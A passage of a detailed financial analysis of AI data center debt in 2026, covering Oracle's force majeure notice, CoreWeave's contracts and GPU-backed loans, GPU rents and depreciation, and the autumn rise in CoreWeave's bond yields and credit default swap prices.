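The same interviews suggest that a September 2026 notice from Oracle made investors more worried about exit clauses. Oracle is the main tenant of Project Jupiter, a large data center campus in New Mexico that a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is developing. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reported on September 24 that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, citing possible delays in securing power. Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent.

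Despite the force majeure notice, Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances and remains responsible for the cost of the project's debt, according to a person familiar with the matter. If the campus misses its planned opening in 2028, Oracle would pay the lower rent that applies during development for longer. Full rent would then start later but last as long as originally planned.

Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9 percent a year on that during development and expects about 11 percent afterward, so it would receive roughly $60 million less in each year of delay. (The same source said that securing power was Oracle's own responsibility, which makes it a little odd for Oracle to claim relief on those grounds.)

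Oracle said the project remained on schedule and that such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle also said it wasn't leaving and that the two sides remained aligned. Oracle's account is plausible because contracts often require a company to give notice quickly or lose its right to relief (CoreWeave and OpenAI allow each other 24 hours). Oracle may have been protecting a right that it never expects to use.

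Lenders weren't reassured. Cape Fear Advisors cites a report that traders were quoting the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. That is a discount of about $1.8 billion, or 30 times the yearly rent at stake for Blue Owl. If Oracle has to cover the debt whatever happens, fear of a late opening can't explain much of the discount. Lenders may have worried more about Oracle's own finances, or doubted that the lease was as strict as the anonymous source claimed.

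### Breach, renegotiation and expiry

If Meta stops paying and CoreWeave terminates the contract, Meta still owes the fees for the rest of the term. CoreWeave can sell the servers or rent them to someone else, but it must subtract the proceeds from what Meta owes. The OpenAI agreement has the same deduction and requires CoreWeave to use its best efforts to find a buyer, but CoreWeave blacked out how much OpenAI would owe.

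This claim is probably worth nearly its full amount against Meta. OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying if it had run short of money, and the claim might then be worth little. But OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any time within the next four months, which would give CoreWeave and its lenders some time to look for another customer.

The customer can leave without paying the remaining fees if CoreWeave materially breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach in time. Either side can also terminate the contract if the other enters bankruptcy, although US bankruptcy law often makes such clauses unenforceable. A breach that allows termination would also trigger the cash trap in four of CoreWeave's seven loans (DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5).

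Customers may do better by asking for a discount. CoreWeave can refuse, but a customer about to place another large order has a lot of bargaining power. DDTL 2.1 limits the effect of such discounts on loan payments. It also has a special repayment mechanism that starts when an amendment reduces a contract's value by 3 percent or more.

By late November 2026, CoreWeave had disclosed no termination, refund or cash trap, and said it was complying with its loan terms. But Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had reclassified $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments in the third quarter "as contracts became cancellable". Some customers had therefore gained the right to leave, even if none had used it.

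A customer can leave without a dispute when its contract expires. CoreWeave's long contracts last four or five years, while its leases on the buildings last 12 to 15. The shorter contracts behind DDTL 5.5 will start to expire around 2029. That loan reportedly pays for capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, according to The Energy Mag.

### What GPUs rent for

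The usual evidence that GPUs lose value quickly is the fall in H100 rents. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis that fell about 57 percent from the second half of 2023 to October 2025.

Rents have since risen. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions with neoclouds, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 in a preliminary sample of 36 listings. The transaction price was more than a third above the roughly $2 that Wiesbach and Vickery gave for 2025, though the two figures come from different data and may not be strictly comparable.

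Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour and its B300 at $10.85 on November 28. EconoTimes calls these implied prices, so they aren't directly comparable with the H100 transactions. They are also volatile, as the changes in the headline took only a week.

CoreWeave says it earns more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. The higher figure is consistent with the B300's price of $10.85 an hour. A megawatt can run about 420 of these chips, which would bring in $40 million a year if rented around the clock.

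These prices can apply to only a small part of CoreWeave's business so far. Across all its data centers, it earned about $9.8 million per megawatt at the third-quarter rate, because it still has many older chips and many contracts signed when prices were lower. If a customer on one of those contracts had left in late 2026, CoreWeave could quite possibly have rented the GPUs to someone else for more.

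Customers have little reason to leave when market rents are high. A customer paying $2 an hour for a chip will try to keep the contract if the chip rents elsewhere for $2.74, and will look for a way out if the market price falls to $1. Feeley makes a similar point about neoclouds in general, that their revenue, collateral and customers all get worse in the same circumstances. The average rent over several years is therefore a poor guide to what GPUs will earn after a customer chooses to leave. It is a better guide when a contract expires, because expiry dates don't depend on the market.

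### How long a GPU lasts

A company that buys GPUs spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. CoreWeave uses six years. Nebius used four until January 2026, when it changed to five.

The choice of depreciation period doesn't affect cash, but it greatly affects reported profit. On $100 million of GPUs, equal yearly charges come to $25 million over four years, $20 million over five and $16.7 million over six. After three years, the GPUs would appear in the accounts at $25 million, $40 million or $50 million. If a lender is still owed $27 million, the book value of the same machines is less than the debt in the first case and nearly twice the debt in the last.

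Feeley objects that neoclouds have lengthened these lives while rents were falling. The counterargument is that old GPUs remain worth running. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At the $2.7 million per megawatt used earlier for electricity and the building, running it costs about 43 cents an hour, before staff and repairs, so an owner who can charge $2.74 an hour won't switch it off. H100s only reached customers in large numbers in 2023, so nobody has yet seen what they earn in their sixth year, but rents would have to fall by more than another 80 percent before they were no longer worth running.

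An owner who is short of power might still replace GPUs sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A chip that lasts six years also may not lose its value evenly. Equal annual depreciation would have reduced an H100's book value by a third in its first two years, while its rent fell by more than half. Six years therefore looks defensible as an estimate of how long GPUs will be useful, but their book value is not a reliable guide to what lenders could sell them for.

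### What the lender recovers after three years

In the earlier example, a neocloud bought GPUs for $100 million, borrowed $70 million at 11 percent and agreed to repay it in 54 monthly payments of $1.65 million. Suppose its customer leaves when a three-year contract ends. After 36 payments, the neocloud still owes $27.3 million. To recover that amount by selling the GPUs, the lender would have to get 27 percent of their original price, plus the costs of the sale.

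The lender can instead have the GPUs rented to another customer. Under the original contract, they brought in $3.27 million a month, of which $0.80 million paid for electricity and the building. Those costs stay the same when the rent falls, so the income left after paying them falls by a larger percentage than the rent.

The table shows the lender's loss at different rents if the GPUs earn income for another 18 months, until the loan's scheduled end, or for another 36 months, until they are six years old. The losses are as of the day the original contract ends, with later income discounted at the loan's interest rate of 11 percent a year.

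| New rent as a share of the old | Monthly income after electricity and building | Loss if the GPUs earn for 18 months | Loss if the GPUs earn for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.47 million | None | None |
| 75% | $1.65 million | None | None |
| 60% | $1.16 million | $8.1 million | None |
| 50% | $0.83 million | $13.5 million | $1.8 million |
| 43% | $0.60 million | $17.3 million | $8.8 million |
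| 25% | $0.01 million | $27.0 million | $26.8 million |

If the loan has to end on time, rent can fall by up to 25 percent and the neocloud can still make every payment. If the lender is willing to wait longer, rent could fall by about 48 percent. The 43 percent row applies the fall in H100 rents between 2023 and October 2025, and in that case even a lender willing to wait loses about a third of what it was owed.

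Finding a new customer also takes time. If the GPUs stood idle for six months, the debt would grow by about $1.5 million in interest, and the building would cost another $3 million. A patient lender would then need 62 percent of the old rent to avoid a loss, up from 52 percent if a new customer arrived immediately. The table also leaves out staff and repairs, which would increase the losses, and any guarantee from the parent company, which would reduce them.

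### Do GPUs lose value faster than the loans shrink?

Feeley argues that neoclouds face a "refinancing wall" because their GPUs lose value faster than the companies repay their loans. He gives the example of a $1 billion GPU cluster with $700 million of debt. He has no resale prices, so he assumes resale values follow rents. On that assumption, the cluster is worth $430 million after two years. He compares this with the full $700 million of debt, without subtracting any repayments.

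But neoclouds do make repayments. On the same terms as the $70 million loan above, a $700 million loan would have shrunk to $431 million after two years. Under Feeley's assumptions, the lender would therefore be almost exactly covered, rather than $270 million short as his comparison suggests.

But his assumption about resale values is probably too generous. A buyer will pay for the income left after paying for electricity and the building, which falls by a larger percentage than rent does. In the three-year example, the GPUs' remaining income is worth about $75 million at full rent and $25 million at half the rent. By the same method, Feeley's cluster, with four years of use left and rents down 57 percent, would be worth about $234 million, nearly $200 million less than the debt. So his conclusion can be right even though his arithmetic leaves out the repayments.

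The lender would lose that money only if the customer also left after two years. A customer with a three-year contract would still be paying the old rent, and each month's payment would reduce the debt.

How much the lender recovers also depends on the rent it relied on at the start. If it had counted on $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, the October 2026 rent of $2.74 would be 34 percent of that. In the three-year example, the lender would lose about $18 million, even with 36 more months of rent. If it had counted on a contract at $4 an hour, the new rent would be 69 percent of the old, and the lender would eventually recover all its money. The $4 is only an assumption, but few customers can have agreed to pay the peak price for several years.

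If rents fall by the same percentage every year, including after the customer leaves, the lender in the three-year example breaks even if the decline is about 16 percent a year. H100 rents fell about twice that fast until October 2025 and then rose, so Feeley's claim fits the first two years of the H100 quite well and the third year badly. He wrote that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his view and that he didn't see one. The October transaction price suggests that a recovery had begun, though one year of higher prices may not count as sustained.

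His "refinancing wall" also doesn't fit CoreWeave's newer GPU loans well, because CoreWeave repays them in monthly installments and doesn't have to replace them with new borrowing. It fits the parent company's unsecured notes much better, because they come due in full on a single date.

### Loans that outlast their contracts

Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave presented DDTL 5.5 as a sign of lenders' confidence in GPU demand, and that its co-founder Brannin McBee said lenders had become comfortable with shorter contracts.

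The loan's sale suggests that investors needed some persuading. The Energy Mag reports that banks first offered it at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar. By the end, the margin was 5.5 points and the price under discussion had dropped to as little as 97 cents. On DDTL 5.0, three months earlier, demand had pushed the margin down by half a point during the sale. CoreWeave described DDTL 5.5 as oversubscribed, but many loans are oversubscribed when the interest rate is high enough.

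However, the extra percentage point over DDTL 5.0 brings in only about $1.7 million over the life of the $70 million loan in the example. That would offset roughly a one-in-five chance of losing $8.8 million, the patient lender's loss if rents fell by 57 percent. If lenders had thought another fall like that was likely, they should have asked for more, unless they were relying on CoreWeave's guarantee.

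They also reduced their risk by limiting the loan to 70 percent of the equipment's cost. At DDTL 4.0's 90 percent advance rate, the lender in the example would be owed $35 million after three years. Even with another three years to collect rent, it would need 60 percent of the old rent to avoid a loss. At a 70 percent advance rate, it would need 52 percent of the old rent. McBee is probably right that lenders were comfortable with shorter contracts, but only with a higher margin and a larger contribution from CoreWeave.

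High rents during the contract don't necessarily help the lenders. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that short contracts let the company "earn premium returns" while prices are strong. At $40 million per megawatt, a neocloud could earn back the price of its GPUs within a year. But if the project is meeting its loan terms, the surplus goes to the parent company, and the lenders receive only their scheduled payments. They could still be owed $27 million after three very profitable years, unless the repayment schedule requires larger early payments.

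Global Data Center Hub points out that the rules for finding new customers under DDTL 5.5 are also secret. Outsiders don't know which GPU generations CoreWeave may rent out again, who decides what the machines are worth when a contract ends, or what the lenders can do if no new customer appears.

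## How much did borrowing costs rise in autumn 2026, and why?

In June 2026, CoreWeave borrowed without collateral at about 9.7 percent a year. By late November, buyers of its unsecured bonds demanded a yield of roughly 18 percent. The prices of the secured GPU loans had barely fallen in October, so investors were mainly worried about the unsecured debt.

### CoreWeave's bonds from April to November

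News reports often gave a yield for "CoreWeave's bonds" without naming the bond, and the company has several. Most of the figures belong to two of them. CoreWeave sold the 9.75 percent notes due in October 2031 in April, and almost certainly sold the 9.625 percent notes due in July 2032 in June. (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) gives a yield of 9.675 percent for the June sale, which is about what a 9.625 percent note yields if it sells for slightly less than $100.)

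CoreWeave's April note sale went very well. The company had just expanded a contract with Meta by $21 billion. It offered $1.25 billion of notes, increased the amount, and sold another $1 billion the following week without the usual investor meetings, according to The Information.

CoreWeave's 2031 notes had been losing value every week since mid-September. KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*, a Reuters story from October 16, put them on course for a fifth weekly fall in a row. The steepest part of the decline came on October 13 and 14. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that the notes were trading at 81 cents on the dollar on October 14, and the company's shares fell 15.5 percent that day. The yield above 15 percent that Phillips and Peck reported for the same day was for the 2032 notes.

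CoreWeave's credit default swaps (CDS), which pay out if the company defaults, became more expensive over the same months. At the end of June, protecting $10 million of its debt for five years cost about $547,000 a year. By October 12 it cost $881,000, and three days later the price passed $1 million. Gavan Nolan, an S&P Global analyst, regards that level (1,000 basis points) as a general sign of distress (cited in Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*).

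Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, describes how prices worsened again in early November after easing in late October. CoreWeave's strong third-quarter results on November 10 brought no lasting improvement. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, reports a record swap price of 1,314 basis points on November 25 and a yield of roughly 18 percent on the 2031 notes.

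| Date | Yield on notes due October 2031 | Yield on notes due July 2032 | Five-year CDS, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | — | 9.675% at issue | 547 at the end of the month |
| October 12 | — | — | 881 |
| October 14 | More than 15% | More than 15% | — |
| October 15 | 15.78%, briefly above 16% | — | Peak above 1,140, then 1,038 |
| November 5 | — | — | Above 1,289 |
| November 6 | — | Above 16% | About 1,155 |
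| Late November | Roughly 18% | — | 1,314 on November 25 |

An 18 percent yield on the 2031 notes corresponds to a price of about $74 per $100 of face value. That yield is consistent with the swap price, because a lender to CoreWeave should earn roughly the Treasury yield plus the cost of insuring against default. Treasury yields were near 5 percent in October, and adding the swap price of 13.14 points gives about 18 percent.

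Reports of the swap price on October 15 differ. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) put it at around 1,000 basis points, while Mark (2026), in *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent*, gave a range up to 1,194. Dealers trade swaps privately, so there is no official closing price, and the price moved a lot that day. A difference of 100 basis points between two reports from the same week therefore doesn't mean much.

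### How a swap price becomes odds of default

In October, several reports put the chance of CoreWeave defaulting within five years at more than 60 percent. That figure comes from the price of credit default swaps on the company's debt and one assumption, not from an analysis of its finances.

Suppose someone sells five-year protection on $100 of CoreWeave's debt at 1,140 basis points. The seller collects $11.40 a year. If CoreWeave defaults and its debt turns out to be worth $40, the seller loses $60. To break even on average, the seller needs a yearly default rate of about 11.40 ÷ 60, or 19 percent. In general, the rate is

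h = s ÷ (1 − R)

where s is the swap price and R is the recovery, the share of the debt that creditors eventually get back.

CoreWeave can default only once, so its chance of default over five years is less than five times 19 percent. If the risk is constant, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−5 × 0.19), or 39 percent, which leaves a 61 percent chance of default. (Compounding once a year instead would give 65 percent.) The same rate implies a 17 percent chance of default in the first year, so even a literal reading of the October price doesn't imply that traders expected CoreWeave to collapse soon.

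Traders usually assume a recovery of 40 percent on unsecured debt. CoreWeave's noteholders could easily get less, because the company has pledged so many of its GPUs and contracts to other lenders. Lowering the assumed recovery to 20 percent reduces the odds of default to 51 percent, because if each default costs the seller $80 instead of $60, a smaller chance of default justifies the same price.

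| Date | Swap price | Odds of default within five years, 40% recovery | Odds of default within five years, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 37% | 29% |
| October 12 | 881 | 52% | 42% |
| October 15, peak | 1,140 | 61% | 51% |
| November 25 | 1,314 | 67% | 56% |

Prior's 68 percent for November 25 is almost the same as the formula's result. For October 15, Reuters reported odds of nearly 63 percent at a price of around 1,000 basis points, but at 40 percent recovery the formula gives only 57 percent for that price. Odds of 63 percent require a price of about 1,190 basis points, the top of the range that Mark reported.

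All these odds are probably too high as forecasts, because sellers of protection want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for their expected losses. CoreWeave is most likely to default when AI companies in general are in trouble, and a seller with other AI investments would then be losing money on those too. If a third of the 1,140 basis points were payment for bearing that risk, the other 760 would imply a 47 percent chance of default, though nobody can observe the real split. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) said in March that wider spreads show investors want more compensation and don't imply imminent default.

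The price of swaps can also rise without anyone thinking CoreWeave is more likely to default. Anyone can buy a swap without owning the company's bonds, and Owen notes that some buyers are hedging other exposure to CoreWeave. If many of them want protection at once, they can push up the price.

The rise from 547 to 1,314 basis points since June is more informative than the level, because the same assumptions apply to both dates. Investors could be demanding a larger premium for risk, but it's hard to believe that this explains most of the rise. They almost certainly thought a default had become more likely.

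### How far the rise spread

CoreWeave was an extreme case, but other data center borrowers also paid more. By late October, at least 18 data center financings in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets had double-digit yields, according to 金融界.

Borrowing costs also rose for the safest data center debt. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said that top-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5 percent at the start of 2026 and nearly 7 percent in October. Landlords sell these bonds against the rent from finished buildings. They have often fixed that rent for many years, so they can't pass on higher interest costs. Campbell thought bond sales would become much harder as yields approached 8 percent. These bonds and similar mortgage-backed ones had raised about $22 billion in 2026 by October, barely as much as a year earlier, even though the industry needed far more money.

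Large technology companies with investment-grade ratings paid about 6 percent on average, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. But only a small part of that increase was specific to AI. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) cites Yuri Seliger, a Bank of America analyst, who found that the margin over Treasuries on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 0.5 points during 2026. For strong industrial companies outside AI, it had widened by about 0.2 points. The 0.3-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what investors were charging hyperscalers for the AI boom, though it's an average and some companies paid much more.

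Swap prices show the same gap between strong and weak borrowers. In early November, swaps on Nvidia's debt cost about 139 basis points, up 76 percent from a month earlier, while Oracle's cost 298. Nvidia's swap price had risen from a very low level and was still about an eighth of CoreWeave's.

The rest of the junk-bond market was fairly calm. On October 13 the average junk bond yielded 3.16 percentage points more than Treasuries, which Tim Holland of Orion Advisor Solutions thought was too little for the risk. The margin on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had jumped from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67. S&P rated CoreWeave a step higher, in the B category, but its notes yielded about 10 points more than Treasuries. Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said they were "trading more like triple-C".

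### Did new bond sales stop?

AI companies worldwide sold $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites these *Financial Times* figures as a sign that financing had become harder to get. September is normally a busy month for bond sales, and the drop came before the worst of the CoreWeave sell-off.

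However, a few very large borrowers account for much of the total, so it can change quickly with their need for money. Lenders were clearly still financing AI in the autumn, as Goldman Sachs counted five AI bond sales totaling $67 billion between October 29 and early November, almost three times September's total. Those sales brought the hyperscalers' total for the year to $296 billion.

Bond sales by junk-rated neoclouds seem to have stopped. Nebius considered selling a high-yield bond in September and shelved it in October, according to a source quoted by Reuters. One shelved sale doesn't prove the whole market had closed. But while CoreWeave's existing notes yielded 15 or 16 percent, a smaller neocloud would have had to offer a similar rate, and few could have afforded it. The neocloud in the earlier one-megawatt example couldn't cover its loan payments at 15 percent.

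Lending continued in October, when banks were selling a $5 billion loan for a neocloud called Volta at a yield above 11 percent. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said of data center projects still far from completion that "there is still a price".

### How much was due to interest rates in general?

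Interest rates were rising for everyone. In September the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate for the first time since 2023. On October 14, figures showed higher inflation than investors expected, and the yield on ten-year Treasuries briefly passed 5.30 percent. CoreWeave's bonds and shares fell heavily the same day. BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the inflation report for the fall, arguing that CoreWeave is unusually sensitive to interest rates because it has borrowed so much against future demand.

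The timing only partly supports this. By October 12, two days before the report, the swap price had already risen from 547 to 881 basis points, more than halfway to its October peak. On October 14, Treasury yields fell back before the end of the day as nervous investors bought government bonds. CoreWeave's bonds didn't recover, and the next day the yield on its 2031 notes passed 16 percent.

Comparing the bonds with the swaps gives a rough idea of the direct effect. CoreWeave's 2032 notes yielded 9.675 percent in June and a little over 16 percent on November 6, a rise of about 6.4 points. Between the end of June and November 6, the swap price rose by 6.1 points. A bond's yield includes the general level of interest rates, while a swap price mostly reflects the risk of default. General interest rates therefore seem to explain well under a point of the increase. (The swap price moved by more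 than a point between November 5 and 6 alone, so the exact difference isn't reliable.)

Higher rates may have had a larger indirect effect. CoreWeave pays a floating rate on many of its GPU loans, and it planned to borrow much more. Each increase in rates therefore leaves less money for its noteholders and makes a default more likely. This effect shows up in the swap price, but there's no good way to separate it from investors' other worries.

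Higher general interest rates were probably the main reason borrowing costs rose for the safest borrowers. If the extra margin on hyperscaler bonds was only about 0.3 points, most of the 1.4-point increase for investment-grade technology companies can't be due to AI.

### Too much debt for the available lenders

Companies in the AI supply chain, including electricity utilities, had borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026 by mid-October, according to an estimate by *The Economist* cited in EconoTimes. Their total debt was more than $3 trillion. Investors expected much more borrowing. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment through 2032, and Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would sell $420 billion of debt in 2027.

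Expected borrowing can push up yields before it happens, because if enough investors wait for a better rate, borrowers have to offer one. An investor who buys a bond at 7 percent loses money if a similar company offers 8 percent a month later. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management asked in October who would want to go first when borrowers and their banks didn't mind offering higher rates on each new deal, even though this reduced the value of the bonds investors had just bought.

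Some large holders were also selling. The bond manager Pimco had bought about $18 billion of debt for a Meta data center in 2025 and $10 billion for an Oracle one in April 2026. By late October it had cut both holdings by about half, according to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Other investors had to buy roughly $14 billion of existing debt while companies were trying to sell new debt.

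Banks and insurers could help less because they limit their exposure to any one industry or customer. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told 金融界 that the bank was close to its limit. It could make room by selling loans or passing the risk to others, but that could take five months. Many banks pass some of the risk to insurers, but a survey by the broker Willis Towers Watson had found several months earlier that some insurers were also at or near their limits for data centers. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening its lending.

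These limits matter more than usual because so many AI projects depend on the same few customers. Meta, for example, is the customer of one data center in Louisiana and another in Texas, so an investor who owns debt from both is relying on Meta twice. When S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative, it did the same for the companies that had borrowed to build the two sites. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, warned that the market might eventually run short of investors willing to take on more of this shared risk, even if there were enough strong companies to guarantee the debt.

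The shortage of lenders best explains why even safe data center bonds became more expensive to issue relative to other safe debt. It explains much less of the rise in CoreWeave's costs. An investor who has reached a limit on AI debt must stop buying Meta's bonds as well as CoreWeave's, but the margin on hyperscaler bonds widened by half a percentage point while the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose by more than seven points.

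### Doubts about revenue and contracts

The research firm Gartner expected AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. It estimated that data center owners would fall $4.9 trillion short of what they needed to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Comparing spending with revenue over the same period overstates the gap a little, since a GPU bought in 2030 will bring in most of its revenue later. But GPUs don't last long enough for that later revenue to close the gap, and lenders to neoclouds want most of their money back within five years.

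Investors had worried about revenue since the summer. In July, Oracle's swap price hit a record as traders tried to work out how cheap Chinese AI models would affect profits from renting out computing power, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). In October, confusion over OpenAI's revenue forecasts added to the concern.

The evidence on current demand was much better. H100 rents in October were higher than in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters, when it also took in more cash than it spent. Nolan, the S&P Global analyst, didn't doubt demand but worried about whether CoreWeave would receive cash quickly enough to justify its spending.

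CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff on October 14 that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of technology company. The company said its backlog "more than supports" its debt, and Deutsche Bank estimated that about two-thirds of that backlog was with investment-grade customers. Both points are reasonable, but they're more reassuring for the GPU lenders than for the noteholders, because the lenders are paid first from the backlog's revenue.

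Investors also began to look more carefully at how customers could leave their contracts, especially after Oracle's force majeure notice in September. The notice probably made the decline worse, but it can't have started it, because it became public on September 24, about a week after CoreWeave's 2031 notes began their run of weekly losses. Exit clauses also explain the trouble at unfinished projects better than they explain CoreWeave's, because many of the company's data centers were already running.

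### The November elections

CoreWeave's swap price rose above its October peak on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. Owen, drawing on a CNBC report, attributes the rise to politics. Democrats won the governorships of Ohio, Texas and Georgia, which have much of the country's planned data center capacity. The incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium on data centers until the legislature passed protections for local communities. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity.

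A moratorium on new data centers would have some benefits for a neocloud, since owners of existing ones could charge more. But CoreWeave had contracts for far more power than it was using, and had to get those sites running before it could collect much of its backlog. A long delay would have left it paying interest on its existing debt while the matching revenue arrived late or never. Investors evidently thought this risk outweighed the benefits.

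The election is a convincing explanation for the jump on November 5, which came during a rout that took about $2.5 trillion off the Nasdaq 100. It is less convincing for the rest of the month. Share prices rebounded on November 9 and AI shares rallied at the end of the month, but CoreWeave's swap price still reached its record on November 25.

### Why CoreWeave's yields rose so much more than others

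Higher interest rates and a shortage of lenders affected the whole AI industry, but they raised borrowing costs for strong companies by only one or two percentage points. The yield on CoreWeave's notes rose by about eight points. Most of the difference is probably due to the company's need to keep borrowing.

The yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds matters because the company must repay the full $2.75 billion of its notes due in October 2031, most likely by selling new ones rather than from its own income. At 18 percent, the yearly interest would rise from $268 million to $495 million. David Royal, the investment chief at the financial company Thrivent, said of AI borrowers' debt that "you can't refinance it at 15%", and John Atkins of PitchBook thought investors were turning against debt that companies would have to replace at such high rates.

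Selling can lead to more selling, as Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in October. If investors fear that CoreWeave won't be able to borrow, they sell its notes. That raises the yield, which makes new borrowing more expensive and gives other investors more reason to sell. A fairly small change in interest rates or expected revenue could therefore end up raising the yield by several percentage points. This would also explain why reporters struggled to find a single trigger for the October sell-off.

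The process takes time, though. CoreWeave's 2031 notes weren't due for another five years, so their high yield in 2026 didn't force the company to refinance them that year. It more urgently needed to pay for the equipment it had promised to install, and it could still use GPU loans for that. In the last week of November, banks were preparing to sell its next Meta-backed loan, for $4.5 billion, at a yield more than ten percentage points below that of its unsecured notes.

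## How exposed were CoreWeave and the landlords that depend on it?

CoreWeave's debt grew by a third in the three months before the October sell-off, from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $47.5 billion at the end of September. On the balance sheet, which deducts unamortized fees and discounts, the figures are $35.1 billion and $46.9 billion. The parent company is liable for $41.6 billion of the September total, according to Global Data Center Hub.

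### Interest against revenue, profit and cash

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, 42 percent more than in the second quarter. It made an operating profit of $207 million after three straight quarterly losses. Its net interest expense was $846 million, and it ended the quarter with a net loss of $709 million.

The second-quarter figures in the table come from the results that CoreWeave (2026) published in August. The last column is the midpoint of the company's full-year forecast minus the figure for the first nine months. Adjusted operating income excludes share-based pay and a few smaller items.

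| Millions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,575 | 3,661 | 4,840 |
| Net interest | 640 | 846 | 1,100 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Operating income | −49 | 207 | — |
| Adjusted operating income | 128 | 379 | 800 |
| Interest as a multiple of adjusted operating income | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Cash from operations, after interest | 679 | 1,975 | — |
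| Cash spent on equipment | 6,422 | 9,441 | — |

Interest as a share of revenue is also the operating margin that CoreWeave needs to break even before tax. It needed 23 percent in the third quarter and made 6 percent, or 10 percent on the adjusted measure. Fortune (2025) reported interest of $311 million a year earlier, which was also about 23 percent of revenue. Over the year, revenue grew to 2.7 times its earlier level, and interest grew just as fast. Growth alone evidently doesn't reduce interest as a share of revenue, because CoreWeave takes on more debt for each megawatt it adds.

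The comparison with operating profit is more encouraging. CoreWeave's ratio of interest to adjusted operating income fell from five to about two in a single quarter, and the company's forecast implies 1.4 by the end of the year. Adjusted operating income would still fall roughly $300 million short of interest in the fourth quarter.

Neither ratio is a good measure of whether CoreWeave can pay its interest on time, because its largest cost is depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter. Before depreciation, interest and tax, CoreWeave earned an adjusted $1.51 billion in the second quarter, or 2.4 times its interest, so it was not close to missing an interest payment.

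Repaying principal is harder. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave had about $1.5 billion of those earnings left after interest, but it repaid $5.2 billion of debt. Some of the repayment was probably routine refinancing, but the company couldn't have made all of it from earnings.

Over the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave spent $17.9 billion more on equipment than its operations brought in. That shortfall was nearly nine times its interest for the same period. The $1.98 billion of operating cash in the third quarter depended on $2.1 billion of advance payments by customers. Other customers were slow to pay, and the amount they owed rose by $1.7 billion.

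The reported interest is also a little too low, because a company can add interest on equipment under construction to the equipment's recorded cost instead of counting it as an expense. CoreWeave did this with $97 million in the first quarter, when its contractual interest was $483 million. It still has to pay that interest to lenders, and the amount will reduce profit later as depreciation.

### If CoreWeave stopped growing

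A company that borrows mainly to grow could in principle stop growing and pay off its debt. If CoreWeave had done that at the end of September, it would have had about $8.6 billion a year for interest and principal, assuming the third quarter's revenue and the second quarter's 59 percent margin before depreciation. Management put the average cost of its debt at 7.9 percent. On those figures, CoreWeave would need seven and a half years to repay the $47.5 billion it owed, longer than the six years it expects its GPUs to last.

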